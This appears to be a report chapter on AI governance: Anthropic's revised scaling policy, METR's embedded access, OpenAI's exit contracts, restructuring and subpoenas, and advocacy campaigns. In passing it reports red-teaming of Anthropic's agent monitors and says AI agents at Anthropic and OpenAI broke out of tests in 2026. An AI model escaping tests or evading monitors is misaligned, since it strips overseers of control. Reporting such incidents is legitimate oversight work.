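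Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The second reason was that governments had shown little interest in slowing AI down. The third was that one company might not be able to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

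GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Staff who expect a warning to shut down their project have a reason to keep looking for evidence that the warning is premature.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, published his own defence the same day. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. He had wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

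Karnofsky's best evidence was Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. To satisfy its third safety level, Anthropic had to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built filters for this, but many other teams had to fit them into its products, deal with complaints about harmless questions that the filters blocked, and make partners who sold access to Claude use the same filters. Karnofsky believed the company would not have managed this without something very like the policy, although he wasn't sure the result had justified all the effort.

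He thought the requirements for the next levels had worked badly. Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the models from the most capable states' spies in that time without a pause that could last years. He thought goals worked best when they were ambitious but achievable. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and rivals just behind it would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

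Critics replied that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when it comes due. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't recall hearing such promises and had seen few specific examples. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz pointed out that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky conceded that he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral promise.

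The published wording supports the critics, because a reader who saw "a public commitment not to train or deploy" in May 2025 had no reason to treat it as an experiment in motivating staff. ARC Evals' exception would also have required a company to announce that its work was no longer safe before continuing. Karnofsky accepted that keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed such an exception would not obviously have been wrong, but he preferred to change it early. The new policy keeps part of the safeguard by requiring Anthropic, if it goes ahead with a high-risk model, to explain its reasoning in the risk report, compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public.

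California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice require large developers to publish safety frameworks. A commenter also objected that a law requiring companies to follow their own frameworks does much less if a company writes one that never obliges it to stop. Karnofsky thought legislators were much more likely to require what companies already did, so he wanted companies to adopt many measures they could carry out. He also agreed that governments "can't leave this up to the companies". One reader wished he hadn't buried this sentence two-thirds of the way through a long document, and others wanted Anthropic to campaign openly for a pause that covered everyone.

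Other readers pointed out that Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that Karnofsky stood to benefit through his wife. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought that Anthropic's policies had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on present harms. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was open for business. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei still defended the change in October as necessary flexibility.

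The people who opposed the policies in 2023 were right about how long the promise would last, and one person who had disagreed with them has since acknowledged this publicly. It is less clear that they were right to call the policies useless, since Anthropic built the filters and governments began requiring published frameworks. An early supporter, who had always expected the policies to work by becoming regulation, now considered that extremely unlikely and preferred the new emphasis on openness.

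### Evaluators in the building

Publishing risk reports is useful only if someone outside the company can check them. METR had been checking Anthropic's since 2025. For its first review, METR read an unredacted report and an internal critique of it, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key staff. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

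METR's access grew over the next year. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating AI research, also drew on evidence from METR's previous review. That evidence included five passages that the public could not see and answers to more than two dozen questions. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. For another review that spring, METR (2026) published two dated versions and an appendix explaining what had changed after new information arrived.

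In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests at both companies, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work within a developer with access to its models and processes. Both then tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic became more open during the talks. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of what evaluators could not see. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

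Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. The METR employees cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or details of how the models are built. Anthropic is setting up three tiers.

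| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | As in the second tier |

METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text. This right is valuable because readers will at least know when METR thinks Anthropic has hidden something important. According to The Decoder, METR said in the summer that investigators of a serious incident need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Anthropic's terms appear to allow much of this, but the test will be whether METR gets that access during an embarrassing incident.

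METR still criticised Anthropic after taking up its new position. On 20 October it published a review of the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings from Anthropic's August risk report. In a heading, Mowshowitz summarised the review as questioning the report's methods but affirming that the risk was low. These judgements can both be correct, because if today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low even if Anthropic's argument for this is flawed. A company that keeps using the same argument for stronger models could make a serious mistake, so the criticism of the methods may matter more in the long run than the finding that the risk is low.

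Outside experts disagreed about how much the arrangement would achieve. John Strand, who owns a security company, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents; the August risk report alone is 186 pages long.

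Even a larger team would have trouble evaluating AI systems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers did not yet know how to properly evaluate even the simplest systems, and that results become less accurate as systems become more complex.

Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent than METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* ("Anthropic chooses METR to evaluate Claude models") reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer and should not, for example, hold its shares or take its money. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting company it named its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued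 in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

### Dependence on access

METR refuses money from the companies, which avoids the most obvious form of dependence, but developers do give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it can pay its staff without Anthropic's money.

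METR can't study unreleased models without the developer's permission. A METR employee once wrote that the companies' willingness to share information limited the group's work more than its size or expertise did. The same person worried that people would wrongly assume METR was officially supervising all the companies and would raise the alarm if it saw anything terrible, an assumption that can benefit a developer even if it breaks no promises.

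SecureBio has a more awkward incentive. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom once the review was finished. SecureBio has published rules for its assessments, which should help it resist pressure, but the hope of better terms still gives it a reason to be tactful, even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to be.

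METR's record is encouraging on this point. It reported weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March, and seven months later it got more access than anyone else. But companies often welcome reports of weaknesses they can fix. It would be harder for METR to keep its access if it concluded, just before a launch, that Anthropic's model was too dangerous to release. Toner's dispute with Altman began over a much milder criticism.

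People with access can also come to speak publicly less often. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of its 2017 grant before publication, and a non-disclosure agreement apparently still covered the results years later. The foundation employee who commented on ControlAI wrote that an increasingly hostile environment limited how open the foundation could be without undermining its partners' work. Advocates who want to learn from earlier attempts at private influence therefore have very little to study, though there may be good reasons for each silence.

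The movement had also invested heavily in work that needs the companies' cooperation. One critic estimated that about 60% of its talent and money had gone into testing models and persuading companies to make promises based on the results. Another commenter thought this was too high and pointed to the many researchers who had kept working on alignment. A METR employee replied that only two or three of METR's staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. If the true share was even half the critic's estimate, advocates had put a large part of their resources into a plan that Anthropic could weaken with one revision to its promises.

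Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful mainly for showing that Anthropic has more control over its evaluators than a bank has over its examiners. A bank can't choose its examiners, decide which of them may publish, revoke their access, or escape the regulator's authority by rewriting its own policy. The six METR employees at Anthropic are there because the company invited them, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 gives evaluators no legal right to enter.

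## Employees, journalists and attorneys general: OpenAI's exit contracts and restructuring

A developer can choose its evaluators, but not which former employees talk to journalists or which public officials supervise it. In May 2024 a journalist reported that OpenAI used contracts to stop former staff from criticising it, and within six days the company began releasing most of them from this restriction. Over the next year and a half, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to give up much of a plan to free its business from its nonprofit's control.

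### The exit contracts

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract that forbids a former employee to criticise the company. The agreement lasted for life, and those who signed could not admit that it existed. Piper wrote that people who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned by working there for an agreed time. It often makes up most of a person's pay at a startup, so staff tend to think of it as wages already received.

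A spokesperson told Vox (2024) that OpenAI would not take equity from people who declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised a little over a day after the report appeared. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said he had not known about it but should have, and that the company was already changing the wording. Piper then published leaked documents. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) described them as evidence that the company had used equity to pressure departing employees. Altman's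 signature was on papers that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, which makes his claim not to have known harder to believe, though he may have signed them without reading them.

On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. It said it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

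Altman's point that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity is a weak defence, because the threat of losing equity can deter criticism without being carried out. If a former employee with $2 million in vested equity saw a 5% chance of losing it by publishing a critical essay, the expected loss would be $100,000, and most people wouldn't write the essay.

### Why OpenAI gave way within a week

Piper had the paperwork, so OpenAI could not dispute for long what its contracts said. Her accusation was also specific, and readers could judge it without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. Almost anybody would object to an employer that threatened to take back departing employees' pay unless they promised lifelong silence.

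OpenAI gave up little by promising not to cancel former employees' equity. If it had never cancelled any, the promise cost it no money, and it could be made in a single message. OpenAI lost some control over what former staff might say, but it did not have to delay a model or turn away an investor.

The employees' worry probably mattered most, because Altman could ignore a safety advocate much more easily than staff whose work he needed. In November 2023 they had threatened to resign together, and the board could not hold out. Six months later they learned that their company, by then worth some $80 billion, might be able to confiscate most of their pay when they left. People inside OpenAI described an uproar.

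He said the wording was already changing, so OpenAI might have dropped the clause from new contracts anyway. But that doesn't explain why the company also wrote to people who had already left, or why it did so that week. The evidence that outside pressure changed a developer's behaviour is therefore stronger in this case than for any of the open letters, although most of the credit belongs to Piper and her sources.

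### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much, because such laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

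1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding benefits that people have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
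4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last two principles depend on a distinction between trade secrets and confidential information, which Saunders, one of the signatories, explained separately in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines a trade secret as information that would help another organisation copy a system, and confidential information as anything the company hasn't published, including internal discussions and safety details of no commercial value. A memo showing that managers had skipped a promised safety test would be confidential without being a trade secret. Under the fourth principle, an employee could publish it if the official channels had failed, or straight away if the company had never set any up. A company that wanted to keep its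 memos private would therefore have a good reason to create the anonymous channel in the second principle.

Companies have made the clearest progress on the first principle. OpenAI had released most of its former staff from non-disparagement agreements twelve days before the letter, so the letter didn't cause that change, and Anthropic made a similar concession in July. But Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026. Progress on the third principle is harder to judge from outside. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't show how OpenAI and Anthropic would treat staff who publicly contradicted them, because both companies agreed with that letter.

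### Similar contracts at Anthropic

In July 2024 Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he knew of similar agreements at Anthropic. Some people who left with severance pay had promised not to criticise the company or to reveal the promise.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had recognised that routine use of these agreements conflicted with its mission and had recently been removing them. He wrote that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

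Habryka called this last remark a "straightforward lie". He was very confident that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign an agreement that explicitly forbade any mention of the agreement itself. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee who had signed the Right to Warn letter, confirmed that his own agreement explicitly forbade this and said the company had since released him. A later critic alleged that Anthropic had also refused at least one employee who objected to the clause.

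Nanda was describing his own contract, so his account is good evidence that McCandlish's explanation was wrong about at least one agreement. But McCandlish had said only that some agreements were unclear, and agreements other than Nanda's may have been. Showing that he lied would also take evidence that he knew what contracts like Nanda's said. Habryka and Nanda described the agreements without quoting them, so readers could not check the wording as they could with OpenAI's.

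Anthropic responded publicly about two months after the news about OpenAI, and only after Habryka had named the company. McCandlish's claim that Anthropic had already started removing the terms may well be true, but former staff who had not heard about the removal would still have believed they had to keep quiet.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the officials who supervise it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to attract investors. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The company's operating agreement ranked OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, above profit.

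In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a *public benefit corporation*, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. It said the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

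Two state attorneys general had the power to block OpenAI's restructuring. Members of the public generally can't sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose, but an attorney general can. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

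Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and coordinated with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

### The argument of Not For Private Gain

In April 2025, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked the two officials to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Their letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), takes its name from the founding document in which OpenAI promised not to advance "the private gain of any person".

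The letter's signatories argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and that building AGI was only one way to pursue it. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project with similar values and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first. The founders had chosen a nonprofit because they expected investors' interests to eventually conflict with this purpose. The signatories quoted Altman, who had told Congress in 2023 that nonprofit control and the other safeguards kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and asked why he now regarded the same safeguards as obstacles.

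Under the plan, the new corporation's directors would have to consider shareholders' profits. Only shareholders could sue if the directors balanced profit and the mission wrongly, and shareholders would usually want more profit. The attorneys general would lose their power over how OpenAI developed AI. The signatories argued that a richer charity would not make up for these changes, because no sum of money could advance the mission as much as control over one of the world's leading AI companies.

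They therefore asked the officials to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to keep the nonprofit in control. Unlike similar calls for justification from Soares and the Future of Life Institute, the first request went to people whose approval OpenAI needed.

OpenAI reasonably answered that a nonprofit gains little by controlling a company that can't afford to compete. The main disagreement was over whether OpenAI had to choose between nonprofit control and capital. OpenAI later issued ordinary shares and kept the nonprofit in charge of appointing directors, so the choice was less stark than the December plan implied.

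### From the first plan to the settlement

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. It also confirmed that it would abolish the profit caps, which Altman said had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI.

A week later, five people from the campaign told the officials that the new plan might be a step in the right direction but did not yet address their concerns. Not For Private Gain (2025), this second letter, explained that control of the votes was not enough, because directors elected by a controlling shareholder would still have to balance profit against the mission. If the nonprofit fired them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice. The campaigners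 asked for the corporation's founding certificate to give the mission priority, and for the nonprofit to get enough power to enforce that priority, including the power to fire directors.

The two attorneys general agreed in October not to object to the restructuring, in return for 20 concessions.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
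| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | "Control", without details | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can halt a release on safety grounds |
| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | Balance the two | Balance the two, by default | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance on everything else |
| Profits above the cap | Go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No cap | No cap |
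| Control of AGI once it exists | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No special right for the nonprofit |
| Promise to help a careful rival that is close to AGI | In the Charter | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | In the Charter, which the corporation must publish |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | "Large", without a figure | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

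### What the critics won and lost

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The campaigners thought the most important gain was the role of the Safety and Security Committee, which stays with the nonprofit. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend all board meetings.

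These promises are also harder to withdraw than a frontier safety policy, which a developer can rewrite on its own. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI can end the agreement only if both parties consent in writing, and a San Francisco court will decide any dispute. Senior staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter. OpenAI must also give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to give up its sole right to appoint directors, and must pay for any experts he hires to review the change.

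The main weakness is that the same people run the nonprofit and the corporation. At the time of the settlement, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, and OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second nonprofit director did not. The nonprofit can replace the corporation's directors, but this power is a weak check if the people who hold it are loyal mainly to the corporation. The agreement requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, which the corporation's compliance officer helps to provide. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Other shareholders can also remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in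 any twelve months.

The nonprofit also lost its claim to govern AGI and to receive profits above the cap. Its new 26% stake was valued at $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion. At that value, the 9–19% stake reportedly planned at first would have been worth $45–95 billion, so the larger stake added $35–85 billion. Outsiders cannot tell whether this makes up for the lost profits, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in detail. The nonprofit will get extra shares if the corporation's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worried that this would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public needed caution.

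### Who deserves the credit

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for OpenAI's reversal in May. They could have taken OpenAI to court, and both the company and Jennings's office linked the reversal to OpenAI's talks with the attorneys general. Jennings had also been reviewing the plan for more than six months when the campaigners wrote to her. Her office says that from the start she wanted the safety mission to come first, the nonprofit to keep control, and the nonprofit to get a fair deal. Her office wrote this after it had won, but any official supervising a charity would be likely to have these concerns.

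The campaigners probably had more influence on the details than on the reversal. The settlement followed much of their second letter by writing the mission's priority on safety into the corporation's certificate and giving the nonprofit power to remove directors. Government lawyers could have thought of both changes themselves, but the campaigners had explained in public why the May plan would fail without them. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had also pressed the officials, sending Bonta a petition on 9 April. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) rebutted it.

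Credit can add up to more than 100% in a case like this. Suppose OpenAI had a 5% chance of keeping nonprofit control if no official could object, 60% with the officials alone, and 75% with both officials and campaigners. By the formula used for Larkfield, the officials' share of the credit is (75 − 5) / 75, or 93%, and the campaigners' share is (75 − 60) / 75, or 20%. The shares overlap because the campaigners could succeed only through the officials.

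Elon Musk's contribution is harder to estimate. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in August 2024, alleging that it had put profit ahead of the public good. Meta, another competitor, also asked Bonta to block the conversion, according to The News International. Fortune (2025) listed Musk's suit among the pressures that preceded the May reversal. OpenAI did not mention the suit as a reason, but it would have had little reason to credit him.

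Musk's attempt to take over OpenAI in February 2025 may have mattered more than his lawsuit. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit to fend him off. The company therefore had a self-interested reason to strengthen the nonprofit's control two months before the campaigners wrote their letter. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called the restructuring a "hastily arranged deal" and promised to keep fighting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

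### Subpoenas to the critics

While the attorneys general were reviewing the May plan, OpenAI used its legal battle with Musk to demand documents from its critics. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that in early August 2025 the company served two subpoenas on the advocacy group Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin had helped write the second letter to the attorneys general, and Encode was working on SB 53, the California AI safety law. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston. NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received subpoenas.

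Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had involved itself in the Musk case by filing a brief, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind it and who paid for it. He called the subpoena routine. According to The Decoder, he also said that companies commonly use a sheriff to deliver such papers, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards.

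Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all. The documents it wanted about Musk's role in Encode did not exist. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked about Musk's money, he would gladly have answered "man I wish" (Fortune, 2025). Instead, OpenAI demanded every document he had on its governance and investors, including his communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, criticised "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in the company's policy work.

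OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about funding, since a billionaire competitor who was suing it might well have funded its critics. Lawyers also often ask for more than they expect to get, and the litigator Ray Seilie pointed out that OpenAI could have demanded even more from Calvin. But asking about funding doesn't require asking which former employees a watchdog has spoken to. After the controversy over its exit contracts, OpenAI must have known that such a demand might frighten people thinking of talking to Johnston.

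The best-known subpoena recipients kept criticising OpenAI. Calvin waited to tell his story until California's governor had signed SB 53, because he did not want to distract from the bill. He then signed the campaigners' November statement on the restructuring, and he was still active in autumn 2026, when he had an exchange with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Johnston gave an interview about his subpoena months later, Futurism reported, and had by then avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted.

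After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. A small watchdog would have to close over a legal bill that a large newspaper could pay.

Nobody can count the people the subpoenas deterred from criticising OpenAI. Some charities now have a second reason for caution, because they may hope for a share of the $25 billion in giving that OpenAI's nonprofit has announced. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the subpoenas and the nonprofit's close ties to the company have unsettled leaders of other nonprofits and foundations.

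## Campaigns and protests against single companies

The Midas Project, one of the watchdogs that OpenAI subpoenaed, began in 2024 as a campaign group. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, had worked for an animal-welfare charity and wanted to press AI companies the way such charities press restaurant chains. Most safety advocates had avoided this approach for years. Many had friends at the companies, and some had serious arguments against such campaigns.

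### The case for and against confrontation

In 2022 Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI safety advocates and AI companies belonged to the same community. He compared this to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace were both part of the "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Readers kept asking him why advocates weren't more hostile to the companies.

His main answer was that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies most likely to respond to it. In 2022 he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which took safety arguments seriously. If they slowed down, or their staff resigned, companies that cared less, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He had made up the dates, and he admitted that a much longer delay might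 change the answer.

Suppose that in 2040 a careful company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one a 30% chance. Pushing the careful company out of the lead then makes sense only if four more years of research would bring the careless company's risk below 20%.

Alexander also thought advocates had a lot to lose. The companies funded good safety teams, gave them the latest models, and were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Researchers elsewhere were mostly neutral or friendly, but might come to see safety advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He was more open to regulation, even rules that favoured big companies, because it could slow the whole American industry at once, though not China's.

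Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, argued the opposite in 2023. She wanted an indefinite global pause on the most advanced models, and she thought advocates who relied on access had little to bargain with. A company can shut out an evaluator whenever it likes, but if the public were angry enough, she wrote, companies might beg evaluators to inspect them. Animal welfare groups have used both approaches on the same company. The Good Food Institute could celebrate Tyson Foods' investment in a "clean meat" startup while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media.

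She also thought the public was ready. YouGov found that 58–61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% when it repeated the poll. The drawback that worried her most was that if Donald Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", his opponents might turn against the idea overnight.

Others feared that if some safety advocates became hostile, companies would stop cooperating with safety advocates in general. Elmore preferred friendly tactics for as long as they worked and ruled out violence completely, but she thought hostility was sometimes effective. She wrote that people often think they hate PETA, an animal-rights group known for provocative stunts, while moving towards its views. One commenter accepted that confrontation sometimes works but guessed that PETA had done more harm than good. They pointed to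 Martin Luther King, who condemned racism very clearly without being especially hostile.

Events in 2026 gave some support to Elmore. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators in, although they did so after their own agents had broken out of tests, not after a protest. Anthropic also gave METR unusually wide access in October, seven months after protesters had gathered outside its office, so it evidently distinguished its evaluators from its opponents. Alexander's argument about who would take the lead is harder to test, because no campaign has yet slowed a leading company enough for a rival to overtake it.

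### How a corporate campaign works

A corporate campaign has a narrower aim than a general protest, which is to get one company to make one change within its power. Campaigners usually begin with a friendly request. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, they increase the pressure, perhaps with a petition, then with protests and approaches to its customers. When the company complies, they publicly stop, because a company that expects the attacks to continue whatever it does has no reason to give in.

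Animal-welfare groups have the best record with campaigns against single companies. An officer at Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the work, counted about 3,000 new company policies in ten years. He reported that nearly 1,000 companies had kept a promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, which was 88% of the companies whose deadline had passed. He had an interest in presenting the programme well, but kept promises are much better evidence of success than promises alone.

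A campaigner who had just left the Humane League to explore similar work on AI doubted that the method would transfer easily. In their experience, a company gives in when it expects holding out to cost at least as much as complying. A restaurant chain knows roughly what cage-free eggs will cost, and they are only one ingredient. An AI company may think that falling slightly behind could lose it the whole market, and no campaign could easily cause a bigger loss than that. Even Google, with more than 90% of web search, treated Microsoft's launch of a chatbot as an emergency.

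Someone replied that the race also makes disruption more expensive, and the campaigner came to agree. Suppose each week of delay costs a company $10 million. A campaign delays the company by one week by distracting its managers and deterring recruits, while the safeguard the campaigners want would delay it by four. The company saves $30 million by holding out. If the race intensifies and each week becomes worth $100 million, it saves $300 million. But if the campaigners ask only for a document that would take two days of the company's time, complying is cheaper in both cases. Campaigners should therefore compare the delay their demand would cause with the delay their campaign can cause. This calculation favours small demands, which a company is also most likely to have met without a campaign.

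The campaigner also worried about vague promises. Food companies readily promise to "strive" for happier animals, but resist naming a standard they could be held to. In 2023, AI campaigners had no agreed set of safety tests to name. Animal groups had faced a similar problem with fast-growing chickens, because nobody yet knew which breeds would be best. They got companies to promise to use, by 2024, whatever breeds a particular certifier approved once it finished its research. An AI company could likewise promise to publish its results on tests that an independent body would choose later.

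### The campaign against Cognition

In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) launched his group's first campaign on 13 June 2024 against Cognition, a startup less than a year old and valued at $2 billion. Its product, Devin, is an AI agent that can browse the web and write and run code. Cognition had published no safety policy that Johnston could find, and it hadn't answered his emails. He asked the company to publish a policy like those of the leading developers, based on testing for dangerous abilities.

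One reader asked why he hadn't chosen a company that trained large models, since Cognition seemed mostly to build on other companies' models. Johnston largely agreed that they mattered more. But those companies were among the biggest in the world, and he wanted a target "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this", as The Midas Project explained. Animal groups had started by getting local restaurants to stop serving foie gras, and years later took on McDonald's over its eggs.

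Another reader doubted that public opinion would affect a company that sold mainly to other businesses, and suggested approaching employees, investors and regulators instead. Johnston replied that animal groups had done especially well with catering companies. A caterer can lose a contract worth millions if one university leaves, and universities care what their students think. The reader conceded the point. Approaching employees was still good advice, because AI companies compete hard for staff, and OpenAI's staff had already shown their power.

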